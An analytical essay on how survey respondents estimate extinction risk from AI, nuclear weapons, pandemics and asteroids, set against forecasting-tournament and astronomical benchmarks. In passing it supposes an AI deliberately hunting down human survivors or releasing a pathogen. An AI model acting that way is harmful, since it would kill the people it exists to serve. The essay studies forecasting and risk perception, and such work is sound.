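# Public estimates of extinction risk from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and asteroids

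## The surveys and the argument built on them

Pollsters and researchers regularly ask the public how likely humanity is to die out, or to lose a large share of its population in a disaster. They also ask about particular causes, such as nuclear war, pandemics, climate change, asteroids and artificial intelligence. A public estimate is the probability that people give in answer to such a question, and researchers usually report the median, or middle, answer. These estimates are often far higher than those of specialists. Campaigners and writers on AI risk nonetheless quote the AI figures as a sign of how seriously people take the danger.

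In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies prediction, surveyed several hundred college graduates, largely from the UK and the US according to Bridget Williams's summary of the results. The institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk* gives their median probability of human extinction from nuclear weapons by 2100 as 2%. 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, an interview with the economist who helped to run the project, gives the same median for extinction from AI by that date.

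The two hazards have little in common. Nuclear weapons have existed for almost 80 years, and two of them destroyed cities. In the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT came out, an AI able to kill everyone was a conjecture. The respondents may have weighed each hazard separately and happened to reach the same number, in which case their figure for AI is a small piece of evidence about its risk. Or the figure may only reflect how people fill in questionnaires, if 2% is what they write for any hazard they think is unlikely but wouldn't rule out.

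### What the surveys measure

The institute ran the survey alongside a forecasting tournament for specialists, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), and both used the same definitions. Extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people were left alive, and catastrophe meant that a hazard killed more than 10% of humanity within five years. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, a blogger's review of the results, points out that the Mongol conquests and the Black Death each killed about a fifth of the world's people, but over decades, so possibly nothing in recorded history would count as a catastrophe. The threshold for extinction is much harder to reach, since people in bunkers and on remote islands would probably survive a nuclear war.

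Specialists distinguish between catastrophe and extinction much more sharply than the public does. For nuclear weapons by 2100, the public median was 10% for catastrophe and 2% for extinction, a factor of five. The medians among superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate short-run forecasts, were 4% and 0.074%, a factor of about 54. Studies also define "catastrophe" differently. Open Nuclear Network (2024) asked about incidents that would kill at least 10 million people before 2045, and the median in a sample of the US public was again 10%. The earlier 10% estimate was for the death of a tenth of humanity, some 800 million people, so the two estimates are for very different events.

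The time horizon matters just as much. The public median for nuclear extinction was 1% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. The superforecasters' medians for the same dates were 0.001%, 0.01% and 0.074%. Someone arguing that the public exaggerates the risk could therefore cite a factor of 1,000 (by 2030) or 27 (by 2100) from the same respondents.

The median and mean of the same answers can also differ widely. Suppose that six people in a group of ten answer 1%, three answer 5% and one answers 80%. The median is 1%, but the mean is just over 10% because a single alarmed or careless respondent raises it. Surveys about extinction attract such answers, which is a good reason to prefer the median, though the median does not reflect the views of a worried minority at all.

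The specialists in these comparisons are either domain experts or superforecasters. Domain experts are selected for their professional knowledge of the hazard. Karger describes them as people who publish in a field such as nuclear risk or work at its frontier in industry. Superforecasters need no such knowledge, and they earned the title by forecasting well on questions about elections, prices and protests that resolved within a year or two. Both groups put in more effort than poll respondents do. In Open Nuclear Network's study of 110 experts and 41 superforecasters, the median participant reported spending nine hours on the two surveys.

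Finally, surveys put the matter to the public in three ways:

- **A number.** Respondents give a probability, as in the 2022 survey.
- **A verbal rating.** Respondents say how likely or how worrying a threat is. In a YouGov poll of 1,000 American adults in April 2023, 46% were "concerned" or "very concerned" about extinction from AI, according to 80,000 Hours' *The public is more concerned about AI causing extinction than we thought*.
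- **A choice of the likeliest causes.** Respondents pick from a list, or name causes unprompted.

These figures can't be converted into one another. The 46% is a share of people, not a probability, and a person may be very concerned about something she thinks has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening.

### An argument for discounting the AI figure

The suspicion that the AI figure is a stock answer can be set out as an argument with three premises and a conclusion.

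1. Public estimates for other catastrophes are too high.
2. People produce their estimate for AI in the same way as they produce the others.
3. The AI estimate does not stand out from the others.
4. The AI estimate is therefore weak evidence about how dangerous AI is.

The premise about other catastrophes offers a way to test the surveys. Nobody can check an estimate of AI extinction against a record, but some other hazards have better-founded figures. Asteroids are the clearest case, and 80,000 Hours cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of about one in a million for extinction by impact. The risk from nuclear war is less certain, but in both studies the public gave the highest estimate of the three groups. Open Nuclear Network found a median of 10% among the public, 5% among experts and 1% among superforecasters.

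Estimates that are consistently too high can still be useful, just as a thermometer that always reads ten degrees too warm is usable once its owner knows to subtract ten. But estimates that barely change with the hazard are like a thermometer that reads 30 degrees in both the refrigerator and the oven, which is useless even though it may be right about some room in between. The argument therefore depends less on people exaggerating the risks than on this second tendency, called compression. Public estimates are compressed when they differ from one another much less than the benchmarks do, a benchmark being the figure used to judge a public estimate too high or too low.

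The best testimony that people produce all these estimates in the same way comes from researchers who have collected them. Karger told 80,000 Hours that people who give a low probability "often" do not know the difference between 2% and one in 300,000. His example was Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, who by his paraphrase told a podcast that she was an optimist about AI and then put the chance that it would cause human extinction at about 15%. The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns for awareness of AI extinction risk and so has no motive to belittle public fear of it, reports that many respondents asked for a probability "would just give a number (sometimes high)", even if they did not see AI as an existential risk at all.

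If respondents would have answered 2% whether AI was harmless or deadly, their answer is not evidence for either. The argument therefore doesn't show that the risk is small.

Nobody appears to have published this argument in full, and the four steps are reconstructed from scattered remarks. The closest printed version is a reader's comment under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. The institute had found that the public's answers fell by several orders of magnitude when it asked for odds and gave examples of rare events. The commenter wondered whether high estimates of AI extinction are "merely an anchoring bias artifact", a by-product of the scale on which people answer, but was referring to experts and superforecasters and did not compare AI with other hazards. An employee of the institute, replying in a personal capacity, thought the effect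 was probably weaker among tournament participants, since most of the experts already held considered views and superforecasters are more comfortable with probabilities. Even if that is right, it does not affect the argument about the public.

### The case for taking the figure seriously

The opposing argument is that people have noticed something about AI, and that their figure, though crude, reflects it. This argument also has to be partly reconstructed. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that ranks AI among the world's most pressing problems, makes part of it. Its article takes the 46% in the YouGov poll "at face value" as a sign that concern about AI is becoming common, but judges respondents' worries about climate change and asteroids as causes of extinction to be off base. The article draws only a lesson about communication from this, but a reader may fairly ask what justifies trusting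 respondents about AI and not about the other two hazards.

A defender of the argument can reply that by 2022 respondents had heard about nuclear war for decades through news, history lessons and politics, but had seen very little public discussion of extinction by AI. If their answers had simply reflected how much dread each topic had accumulated, they should have rated nuclear war far above AI. Instead they rated the two about equally, before the products that made AI widely discussed had come out. On this view, something about the idea of AI must have raised their estimates, as history did for nuclear war.

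The tournament's forecasters gave AI the highest probability of causing literal extinction among the hazards they considered. Astral Codex Ten guesses that this is because an AI "can deliberately hunt down survivors". A virus does not seek out the people it has missed, and a nuclear exchange ends once the missiles are used. People can understand this difference without technical training. On this view, lay respondents who rate AI on a par with nuclear war have understood something that the lack of any precedent would otherwise hide.

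The comparison with specialists also helps the defender. AI experts in the tournament gave a median estimate of 3% for extinction from AI by 2100, higher than the public's 2%. For nuclear extinction, the experts' median was 0.55%, well below the public's. The discounting argument relies on the public exaggerating extinction risks, but if the experts are the benchmark, the public doesn't seem to exaggerate the risk from AI.

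This argument is stronger than it first looks, but the point that AI could hunt down survivors also counts against it. If the public had understood that AI is unusually suited to killing the last survivors, its median estimate for extinction from AI should have been higher than its median for extinction from nuclear war, which is very likely to leave survivors, but the two were equal. The expectation that nuclear war would start with a higher estimate assumes that respondents convert dread into percentages proportionally, which Karger doubts. Respondents who think both events are remote may give the same small number for each, even if they have heard much more about one of them.

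### Four ways to stand out

Much of the disagreement is about the premise that the AI estimate does not stand out. An estimate can stand out in at least four ways. It can be a higher number, rank higher, have a higher inflation ratio, or rise faster over time. Whether the AI estimate stands out in the surveys depends on the measure.

The plainest meaning is that the public gives AI a higher probability than other hazards, but AI and nuclear war tied at 2% in the 2022 survey. Such comparisons are reliable only within a single survey. Rethink Priorities' *British public perception of existential risks* (2024) refers to an earlier American survey with a median of about 15% for extinction from AI by 2100. Comparing that with the 2% for nuclear war would make the public's estimate for AI look more than seven times as high, but the gap could come entirely from a different sample, date or wording.

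AI tends to trail other risks when people rank them. In a 2023 YouGov poll that let respondents pick up to three likely causes of extinction, 55% picked nuclear war and 17% picked AI. Commenters on the Existential Risk Observatory's results correctly objected that a ranking gives little information about probability, because someone who thinks extinction is almost impossible and someone who expects it within their lifetime can give the same ranking.

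The inflation ratio is the public estimate divided by the benchmark. With superforecasters as the benchmark, the ratio for extinction by 2100 is about 27 for nuclear weapons (2% over 0.074%) and about 5 for AI (2% over 0.38%). With domain experts, it is about 3.6 for nuclear weapons and 0.7 for AI. The estimate for AI is therefore the less inflated of the two on both benchmarks. This doesn't prove that people judge AI with more discernment, because compression would also produce a lower ratio for AI. If everyone answered 2% for every hazard without thinking, the ratio would be smallest for whichever hazard the specialists considered most likely to cause extinction, and of these two that is AI.

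The remaining sense is a faster rise over time. This offers the best hope of defending the AI figure, because a fixed habit of writing a small number cannot by itself produce a trend. The Existential Risk Observatory has four times asked Americans to list the three events most likely to cause human extinction within a century, recruiting about 300 people through an online platform. The share who listed AI was 7% in December 2022, 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024 and 24% in the latest survey. The Observatory calls the method rough and puts little weight on the 24% alone, but the size of the increase since 2022 is hard to explain by sampling error.

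The share of people who thought of AI rose, but someone can add AI to a list without raising the probability she gives it. The series also doesn't show why more people thought of AI. They may have watched the systems improve and drawn their own conclusions, or they may have repeated researchers' warnings, in which case the public figure adds little to expert opinion.

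## What an estimate must exceed to count as too high

Some of the four hazards offer a much better benchmark than others. Astronomers can count the asteroids in nearby orbits and work out how often one hits the Earth. Past epidemics also provide a record, though a patchy one. But no nuclear war or AI has killed a tenth of humanity, so for those two hazards the benchmark is only what better-informed people expect.

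Where a record of past events exists, it can be turned into a probability. If an event has a chance p of happening in any one year, the chance that it happens at least once in n years is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to np when np is small. An event with one chance in 10,000 each year therefore has a chance of about 1% per century. The formula assumes that the yearly chance stays the same, which is reasonable for asteroids but doubtful for anything that people can cause or prevent.

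### Asteroids

Nugent, Andersen and colleagues (2025), in *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context*, calculated how often the Earth collides with an object at least 140 metres across. They simulated five million near-Earth objects, which are asteroids and comets whose orbits bring them close to the Earth's, and followed each for 150 years. Three hit the Earth, which is four chances in a billion per object per year. Multiplying by the 22,800 objects of this size that probably exist gives about nine impacts in 100,000 years, or a little under a 1% chance per century. This estimate is uncertain because it rests on only three hits. Two would have given six impacts in 100,000 years, and four would have given twelve. Two other recent calculations give four impacts in 100,000 years, and one from 1958, when astronomers knew of far fewer such objects, gives 4.6.

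An object 140 metres across is much too small to threaten the species, and one that fell in the ocean might kill nobody. *NEOWISE Observations of Near-Earth Objects* (2011) gives 1 kilometre as the size above which an impact could cause a global catastrophe, and about 700,000 years as the average time between such impacts. That is a chance of one in 7,000 per century, or 0.014%. Sky at Night Magazine's *These are NASA's top 5 biggest asteroid threats* gives 500,000 years, which raises the chance to 0.02%. The asteroid that wiped out the dinosaurs was about 10 kilometres across. Physics Today's *The threat from cosmic flotsam* puts the chance of a similar impact at about one in a hundred million per year, or one in a million per century, which matches Toby Ord's estimate for extinction from an impact.

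The benchmark for extinction from an asteroid impact is between 0.0001% and 0.02%, and probably near the bottom of that range, because a kilometre-wide asteroid would very probably leave at least 5,000 people alive. In the worst cases, though, dust from a large impact could block enough sunlight to stop photosynthesis.

Even the upper figure overstates the danger in this century, because it doesn't account for the asteroids astronomers have already found. Nesvorný, Vokrouhlický and colleagues (2024) estimate in *NEOMOD 3* that 830 ± 60 near-Earth objects are more than 1 kilometre across. Astronomers have already catalogued 863, according to Sky at Night Magazine. The two numbers are not exactly comparable, because astronomers often infer size from brightness, but few objects of this size can be left to find. According to Nugent and colleagues, none of the objects found so far has a meaningful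 chance of hitting the Earth. Bennu, the first asteroid on the magazine's list of threats, is half a kilometre wide and has a 0.037% chance of impact in 2182.

An estimate of a 1% chance of extinction by asteroid this century is therefore at least 50 times too high, even if every impact by an asteroid over 1 kilometre wide killed everybody. It is probably thousands of times too high. This conclusion doesn't depend on trusting any forecaster.

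### The tournament behind the other benchmarks

The benchmarks for the other hazards come mainly from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts.

Karger described the tournament's four stages to 80,000 Hours. Participants first gave forecasts in private. The organisers then put them in separate teams of superforecasters and experts and asked them to revise their forecasts. Next, they merged the teams so that the two groups had to argue with each other. Finally, each team saw the other teams' forecasts and could revise once more. Participants had to explain their forecasts throughout, and the organisers paid cash prizes for the explanations that teammates voted most useful. The tournament medians in this section come from the final stage, except those from a separate questionnaire.

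The median expert put the chance of extinction from all causes combined by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. For catastrophe, the figures were 20% and 9%. Months of argument hardly changed either group's estimates. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) suggests that participants were looking for evidence that confirmed what they already thought, which is easier when no result will ever prove them wrong.

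The expert groups were small. Thirteen nuclear specialists forecast nuclear extinction, so recruiting a few different people could have changed their median substantially. Fourteen biorisk experts joined the tournament, eight of them graduate students, and only seven completed the final questionnaire on extinction from pathogens.

The experts were also not representative of their fields. The organisers recruited them partly through organisations that work on existential risk. Readers commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement quote figures from its full report showing that 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find the best ways to do good, and many of its members prioritise preventing human extinction. People recruited from this movement probably worry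 about extinction more than others in their professions. The same readers point out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

Karger thinks selection could also have worked the other way. The most worried specialists may have been too busy trying to reduce the risks to spend 50 hours forecasting them. Three superforecasters told him they would not take part because they thought the experts were wrong, so those who did may have been more worried than superforecasters in general. He also warns against assuming that the truth lies between the two medians. Very little research exists on how well anyone forecasts events with tiny probabilities, because the event will nearly always fail to happen whether a person forecasts 1% or one in a million.

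The tournament did include one question with a usable record behind it. Participants forecast extinction from causes outside human control, such as asteroid impacts and solar flares. The experts' median was 0.004%, and the superforecasters' was virtually identical. Karger takes this as evidence that experts aren't just more alarmed about everything, and the result is mildly reassuring about both groups. Still, 0.004% is 40 times the chance of another dinosaur-killing impact, and it isn't obvious that other natural causes make up the difference, so the experts may have been too high as well.

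### Pandemics

According to Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, teams of forecasters usually estimated from history that the yearly chance of a pandemic killing more than 1% of humanity within five years is 0.1% to 0.5%, and most often 0.3% to 0.35%. At 0.3% to 0.35% per year, the chance of at least one such pandemic by 2100 is between 20% and 24%. The teams disagreed about which centuries to count and how far to trust old death tolls.

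Most participants then gave estimates well below the historical rate. For a natural pathogen that kills 1% of humanity, about 80 million people today, the superforecasters' median was 3.63% and the biorisk experts' was 8.14%. Their main reason was modern medicine. One team added that many of the worst epidemics struck people with no immunity to a disease that was already common elsewhere, as smallpox did in the Americas, whereas in a well-connected world such an epidemic would require an entirely new human pathogen. Travel and ageing populations, however, increase the risk.

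The record covers only the mildest of the outcomes that forecasters considered:

| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Biorisk experts |
|---|---|---|
| Natural pathogen kills more than 1% | 3.63% | 8.14% |
| Natural pathogen kills at least 10% | 1% | 0.85% |
| Natural pathogen causes extinction | 0.0018% | 0.01% |
| Engineered pathogen kills more than 1% | 4% | 10.25% |
| Engineered pathogen kills at least 10% | 0.8% | 3% |
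| Engineered pathogen causes extinction | 0.01% | 1% |

The superforecasters' median probability for a natural pathogen falls by less than a factor of four when the death toll rises from 1% to 10% of humanity, but by a factor of more than 500 between 10% and extinction. The benchmark for a survey question about "a pandemic that wipes out humanity" is therefore thousands of times lower than the historical rate of very bad pandemics would suggest. A respondent who has that history in mind may be well informed about pandemics and still greatly overestimate the risk of extinction.

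Forecasts for engineered pathogens have much less support. Most teams counted no past use of a biological weapon on the relevant scale, and they disagreed about how hard it would be to make a sufficiently lethal virus and whether anyone would want to release one. The organisers feared that open discussion might produce dangerous information, so they asked the extinction questions outside the main tournament, in a private questionnaire where participants gave no reasons.

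The expert median of 1% for extinction by an engineered pathogen comes from that questionnaire, which only seven experts completed, and it seems inconsistent with their other answers. Their median estimate for the number of biological attacks that would kill more than 100,000 people by 2050 was zero, both for attacks by states and for attacks by other groups. Williams suggests that the experts may not have connected their overall estimate with their estimates for particular routes, or that they may have had in mind a route the questions left out, such as an AI that releases a pathogen.

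A public answer of 1% for extinction by natural pandemic would thus be at least 100 times too high by either group's figures. If engineered pathogens count, the same answer would be about 80 times the superforecasters' median and almost equal to the experts'. When a survey asks about "pandemics" without separating natural from engineered ones, its results can't show how much the public overestimates the risk, if at all.

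### Nuclear war

Forecasters disagreed about what base rate the history of nuclear weapons implies. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of their reasoning, the most common base rate for nuclear catastrophe was zero, because Hiroshima and Nagasaki fell far short of the tournament's definition. Others counted hostile uses of nuclear weapons, which gives one or two events in 77 years. Some excluded the Second World War as an exception, which brought the count back to zero.

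Some forecasters applied the rule of three, a statistical shortcut for events that have never happened. If an event has not occurred in n trials, one can be 95% confident that its chance per trial is below about 3/n. After 77 years without a nuclear catastrophe, this puts the yearly chance below about 3.9%. But a yearly chance of 3.9% adds up to about 95% by 2100, so the absence of past catastrophes alone rules out almost no forecast.

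Some participants tried to estimate how many near misses there had been, such as the Cuban missile crisis, and how likely each was to end in war. That requires judging every incident, and some may still be secret. One team reported that its choice of base rate alone could change the result by "an order of magnitude, or even more".

A second problem is whether a nuclear war would cause human extinction. Survivors are likely in remote places, and forecasters noted that most warheads would fall on the Northern Hemisphere. The main route to extinction is nuclear winter, in which soot from burning cities blocks sunlight and cools the planet. Nobody has tested the models of nuclear winter, which rely on uncertain comparisons, such as with volcanic eruptions, and on assumptions about how many weapons explode, where and in what season. Some participants thought that even a war between India and Pakistan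 could cause a catastrophic winter, while others doubted that a global war would. Several also noted that much of the research came from people who had campaigned for arms control, but they could not tell whether the models had led these people to campaign or the campaigning had influenced the models.

The medians reflect this dispute. For nuclear catastrophe by 2100, the superforecasters' median was 4% and the domain experts' was 8%, a factor of two apart, but their medians for extinction differ by a factor of more than seven. Dividing each group's extinction median by its catastrophe median suggests that the superforecasters thought a catastrophe had roughly a one in 54 chance of going on to kill nearly everyone, and the experts one in 15. The institute also concludes that the groups probably disagreed more about nuclear winter than about the chance of war.

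The public's 2% for nuclear extinction exceeds both medians, 0.074% and 0.55%, and the four earlier estimates that the institute lists, which run from 0.005% to 1.58% and define the outcome in slightly different ways. It therefore appears too high against every available benchmark, though the gap ranges from about a quarter higher to 400 times as high. The evidence that the public overestimates the risk is much weaker for nuclear catastrophe, because its median of 10% is close to the experts' 8% and no record exists that could show either to be wrong.

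### Artificial intelligence

For AI, the forecasters had no past event even comparable to Hiroshima to argue about. Before any discussion, the AI experts' median private forecast of extinction from AI by 2100 was 6%, and the superforecasters' was 0.5%. By the end these had fallen to 3% and 0.38%, which narrowed the gap in percentage points but left the experts' median about eight times the superforecasters'. For catastrophe, the final medians were about 12% and 2%.

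Little of this eightfold gap in extinction risk estimates came from different views of the technology. According to Karger and colleagues, the experts expected advanced AI by 2046 and the superforecasters by 2060. The two groups disagreed more about its consequences. The experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100, while the superforecasters gave 2% to 3%. The superforecasters were also more confident that regulation would keep dangerous systems out of use. Karger and colleagues add that the people most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and that they overestimated how worried everyone else was.

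The institute then ran a follow-up with 22 people, chosen because they disagreed strongly. Those concerned about AI put the risk at 25% and the sceptics at 0.1%. Participants spent 50 to 100 hours on the arguments and, Karger believes, understood each other well by the end, but their estimates barely changed. They also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and might change their minds, but the best of these could be expected to narrow the 25-point gap by only about one percentage point.

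Both camps thought it about 90% likely that AI would surpass people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. The concerned group gave a 40% chance to a broader set of disasters, including extinction, within the next 1,000 years, and the sceptics gave 30%. Much of the dispute is therefore about when things might go wrong. Informed people disagree most about the risk by 2100, so the benchmark for the public's answers is weakest for survey questions about that date.

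### How the forecasters have done since 2022

The forecasts closed on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out. Since then, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions have resolved, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the forecasts with what happened.

Superforecasters and AI experts both underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and AI experts 8.6%. For the score that models achieved on MMLU, a broad test of language models' knowledge, the probabilities were 7.2% and 25%. Across four such benchmarks, the averages were 9.7% and 24.6%. The forecasters were too optimistic about the price of green hydrogen and about machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air, so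 they didn't underestimate technology in general.

The institute's results don't support treating the experts' 3% as the better benchmark for AI risk, and accuracy on questions about test scores doesn't guarantee accuracy about extinction. The two groups were about equally accurate over all the resolved questions, and individual accuracy had no significant correlation with views on any long-term risk.

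There is still a narrower reason to think that the superforecasters' 0.38% is out of date. In a questionnaire after the tournament, the superforecasters who replied gave a median of 0.225% for extinction from AI by 2100. Their median rose to 1% when they assumed that artificial general intelligence (cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or that transforms the world to a comparable degree) would arrive by 2070. The experts' median rose from 2% to 6%. By the superforecasters' reasoning, anyone who now thinks its arrival by 2070 is much likelier than they did in 2022 should move towards 1%, which is half the public's figure, whereas 0.38% is less than a fifth of it.

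The check also supports using these groups as a benchmark. On the resolved questions, an educated sample of the public did far worse than the tournament's participants, scoring at the equivalent of their third percentile. Medians, which this section uses as benchmarks, did much better than individual forecasters. However, individual forecasters could not beat a simple rule that nothing will change. That rule gives human extinction a probability of zero, a forecast that would look correct until extinction occurred.

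### What a 2% answer would mean for each hazard

The public's estimate was 2% for both nuclear war and AI, which makes it a convenient figure to compare with the benchmarks. The last column below gives the inflation ratio of that 2% to the highest and lowest benchmarks for extinction. Each range covers a century for asteroids and the years to 2100 for the other risks, with the tournament's two medians as its ends.

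| Hazard | Evidence behind the benchmark | Benchmark for extinction | A 2% answer divided by the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroids | Counts of objects, impact rates | 0.0001% to 0.02% | 100 to 20,000 |
| Natural pandemics | Record of lesser pandemics, forecasts | 0.0018% to 0.01% | 200 to 1,100 |
| All pandemics | As above, with engineered pathogens | 0.012% to 1.01% | 2 to 170 |
| Nuclear war | Disputed record, forecasts | 0.074% to 0.55% | 3.6 to 27 |
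| AI | Forecasts only | 0.38% to 3% | 0.7 to 5 |

The public demonstrably overestimates the risk of extinction from asteroids, since no plausible error in the astronomy could make a 2% answer correct. The evidence of overestimation is nearly as strong for natural pandemics, though the benchmark there depends on forecasters. The public probably overestimates the risk from nuclear war too. It is undecided whether the public overestimates the risk from engineered pandemics and AI, and its estimate for AI could be too low.

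The ratios of public to specialist estimates also shrink as the evidence gets thinner. This would happen if the public's answers were compressed into a narrow range, but specialists may contribute too, if they drift towards answers of about one percent when they have no record to go on. Their figures for AI would then be inflated as well, and the public's would look reasonable only by comparison.

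## Public estimates for several hazards in one survey

The Forecasting Research Institute asked about AI and nuclear war in one survey and in the same percentage format, so the tie at 2% can't come from different pollsters asking in different ways.

### The graduates and their questions

The institute surveyed 912 college graduates, of whom about 480 answered the nuclear questions. Most adults in the UK and the US have no degree, so the sample is narrower than the institute's term "public survey" suggests. Graduates probably handle percentages better than the average adult, so their mistakes with percentages are likely to be at least as common in the general population.

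They answered a selection of the tournament's questions. For extinction and catastrophe they gave separate percentages for 2030, 2050 and 2100. The nuclear questions concerned "incidents involving nuclear weapons", which excluded accidents at power stations. The Forecasting Research Institute avoided the phrase "nuclear war" so that terrorist attacks would count and nobody had to decide which uses of a weapon amount to a war.

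Williams notes that the graduates, unlike the tournament's participants, gave only numbers. There is now no way to tell whether a respondent who wrote 2% for AI was picturing a machine that attacks its makers, a computer that launches missiles by mistake, or no specific scenario.

The table compares the graduates' medians with those of the superforecasters and the domain experts. For extinction from any cause, the expert figure is the median of all the tournament's experts.

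| Question | Public | Superforecasters | Experts | Public ÷ superforecasters | Public ÷ experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from any cause by 2100 | 5% | 1% | 6% | 5 | 0.8 |
| Extinction from AI by 2100 | 2% | 0.38% | 3% | 5.3 | 0.7 |
| Extinction from nuclear weapons by 2100 | 2% | 0.074% | 0.55% | 27 | 3.6 |
| Nuclear catastrophe by 2100 | 10% | 4% | 8% | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| Nuclear catastrophe by 2030 | 4% | 0.5% | 1% | 8 | 4 |
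| A nuclear weapon kills over 1,000 people by 2030 | 7% | 4% | 4.5% | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| A nuclear weapon kills over 1,000 people by 2024 | 2% | 1.5% | 2% | 1.3 | 1 |

The graduates' estimates for the use of a single nuclear weapon were close to the specialists'. Only four nuclear experts answered that question, but 12 experts from other fields gave 6% for 2030, and the five who specialise in extinction risks in general gave 9%, more than the graduates did. The graduates also expected 12 countries to have nuclear warheads by 2050, while the superforecasters expected 11. The graduates were not noticeably alarmist on questions like these, where news coverage provides most of the information needed.

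The graduates' nuclear estimates diverge from the specialists' on extinction, where the graduates' median is 27 times the superforecasters'. The graduates put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe at 2.5 times the superforecasters' figure. Their estimates also imply that one such catastrophe in five would kill nearly everyone, compared with one in 54 for the superforecasters, a further factor of about 11. This breakdown is crude, because the person with the median answer to one question may not have the median answer to the other. Most of the excess therefore comes from the graduates' view of what a nuclear war would do, and much less from their view of how likely one is.

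For AI, specialists' estimates do imply odds near one in five that a disaster would cause extinction. The superforecasters' medians imply about one in six, and the AI experts' imply one in four. The graduates in effect treated nuclear war as being as hard to survive as specialists think an AI disaster would be. If they applied similar odds to AI, that would explain why their AI figure is less inflated than their nuclear one, without any special insight into AI.

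The ratio for AI also depends on which AI experts are used for comparison. Forecasts for distant dates such as 2100 can't be scored yet, so the organisers rewarded participants for predicting what the other participants would forecast, a method called reciprocal scoring. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI forecasts with the institute, reports separate medians for the fifth of each group that did this best. For extinction from AI by 2100, the median was 0.24% among the five best-scoring AI experts and 0.088% among the 16 best-scoring superforecasters. The graduates' 2% is about 8 times the first figure and 23 times the second.

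Five people is a very small sample, and it is far from clear that people who are good at guessing their colleagues' opinions are also good at estimating extinction risk. Hadshar adds that the superforecasters may have scored well because they are a small group who had often discussed forecasts with one another. Still, the public's AI estimate is lower than that of the AI experts as a group, but not lower than that of the AI experts with the best scores.

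### Whether the graduates' answers fit together

The graduates' probability estimates were mostly consistent with one another. Their median of 5% for extinction from any cause leaves room for 2% from AI, 2% from nuclear weapons and a little for everything else. Medians don't have to add up in this way, so the consistency is only weak evidence that the graduates weren't choosing numbers at random.

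The institute also asked in what year humanity would die out and how many people would be born from 2023 onwards. The median answers were 2500 and 9 billion. A constant annual risk that gave a 50% chance of extinction by 2500 would give about an 11% chance by 2100, roughly twice the graduates' direct estimate.

The graduates' estimate of 9 billion future births is inconsistent with their extinction date of 2500. About 130 million people are born each year, so 9 billion births would take 69 years, and humanity would have to end or stop having children in the early 2090s. Lasting until 2500 at the current birth rate would mean about 62 billion births, roughly seven times the graduates' estimate. The superforecasters and experts also gave too few births for their own extinction dates, by a factor of three or four according to Williams. Many graduates may have answered the question about the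 number of future people with something close to the present population.

A reader commenting under Williams's summary suggested that people arrived at the extinction date by imagining a scenario or two and guessing a year, without thinking about probabilities at all. Without written reasons, this explanation can't be ruled out, and it would also apply to the 2% figures.

### Asteroids, volcanoes and pathogens

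Public estimates for hazards with a real historical record would be the most useful for judging whether the public overestimates every catastrophe, but the survey is weakest on these hazards. It has no median estimate from the graduates for natural or engineered pandemics, because only tournament participants received the private questionnaire on pathogens.

The tournament asked about causes outside human control, such as asteroids and volcanoes. Hadshar's comparison of the hazards gives the superforecasters' medians for this question, including 0.05% for catastrophe by 2100, but no figure for the public. A public median would not cover natural disease anyway, because the question's rules excluded natural pathogens, according to *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions made in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

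The 2022 survey therefore supports the premise that public estimates for other catastrophes are too high, but its evidence comes from only one hazard, nuclear weapons, and is firm only for extinction.

### A second public sample on nuclear war

*Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024), a study the institute ran with the Open Nuclear Network, reports that the public gave a 10% chance to a nuclear disaster killing 10 million people by 2045. That was ten times the superforecasters' estimate and twice the experts'.

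The researchers recruited the public respondents from the institute's earlier studies, whose participants had originally answered Facebook advertisements aimed at users interested in global news and geopolitics. They received $20 for each of two shortened surveys. The experts and superforecasters received $525 on average, and many wrote several thousand words. The public respondents were probably better informed about world affairs than most people, though people who follow the news closely may also have a darker view of the world.

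The fieldwork began in March 2024, two years into the war in Ukraine. Williams and colleagues cite online polls in which the share of American adults who thought a nuclear war within ten years "very likely" or "fairly likely" rose from 34% in February 2022 to 67% in February 2024. A median of 10% seems low by comparison. The polls did not specify a death toll, so a respondent could hold both views, but "fairly likely" would not normally seem to mean 10%.

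The 2022 study asked about a nuclear war that kills a tenth of humanity, and the 2024 study asked about one that kills more than 10 million people. Any war that met the first threshold would also meet the second, so the smaller toll should get the higher probability. The public's estimates fit this, at 6% for the larger toll by 2050 and 10% for the smaller by 2045, as did the experts', at 3.4% and 5%. The superforecasters' estimates did not, at 1.83% for the larger toll and 1% for the smaller. The dates differ by five years and the panels were not identical, so individual forecasters may not have contradicted themselves. But the superforecasters' estimate is the benchmark that makes the public look worst on nuclear war, and it changed by about a factor of two in the opposite direction from the one the death tolls imply. This makes the tenfold ratio of public to superforecaster estimates less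 reliable.

An older comparison suggests that lay and expert views of nuclear risk have not always differed. In 1997 the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked 11 nuclear experts and 23 people who followed current affairs but had no special training how likely it was that nuclear weapons would be used in combat in the next 50 years. Williams and colleagues give the medians as 29% for the experts and 30% for the others. The samples were tiny, and the question covered any use in combat, a kind of event on which the 2022 graduates also came close to the specialists.

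### Extinction from any cause

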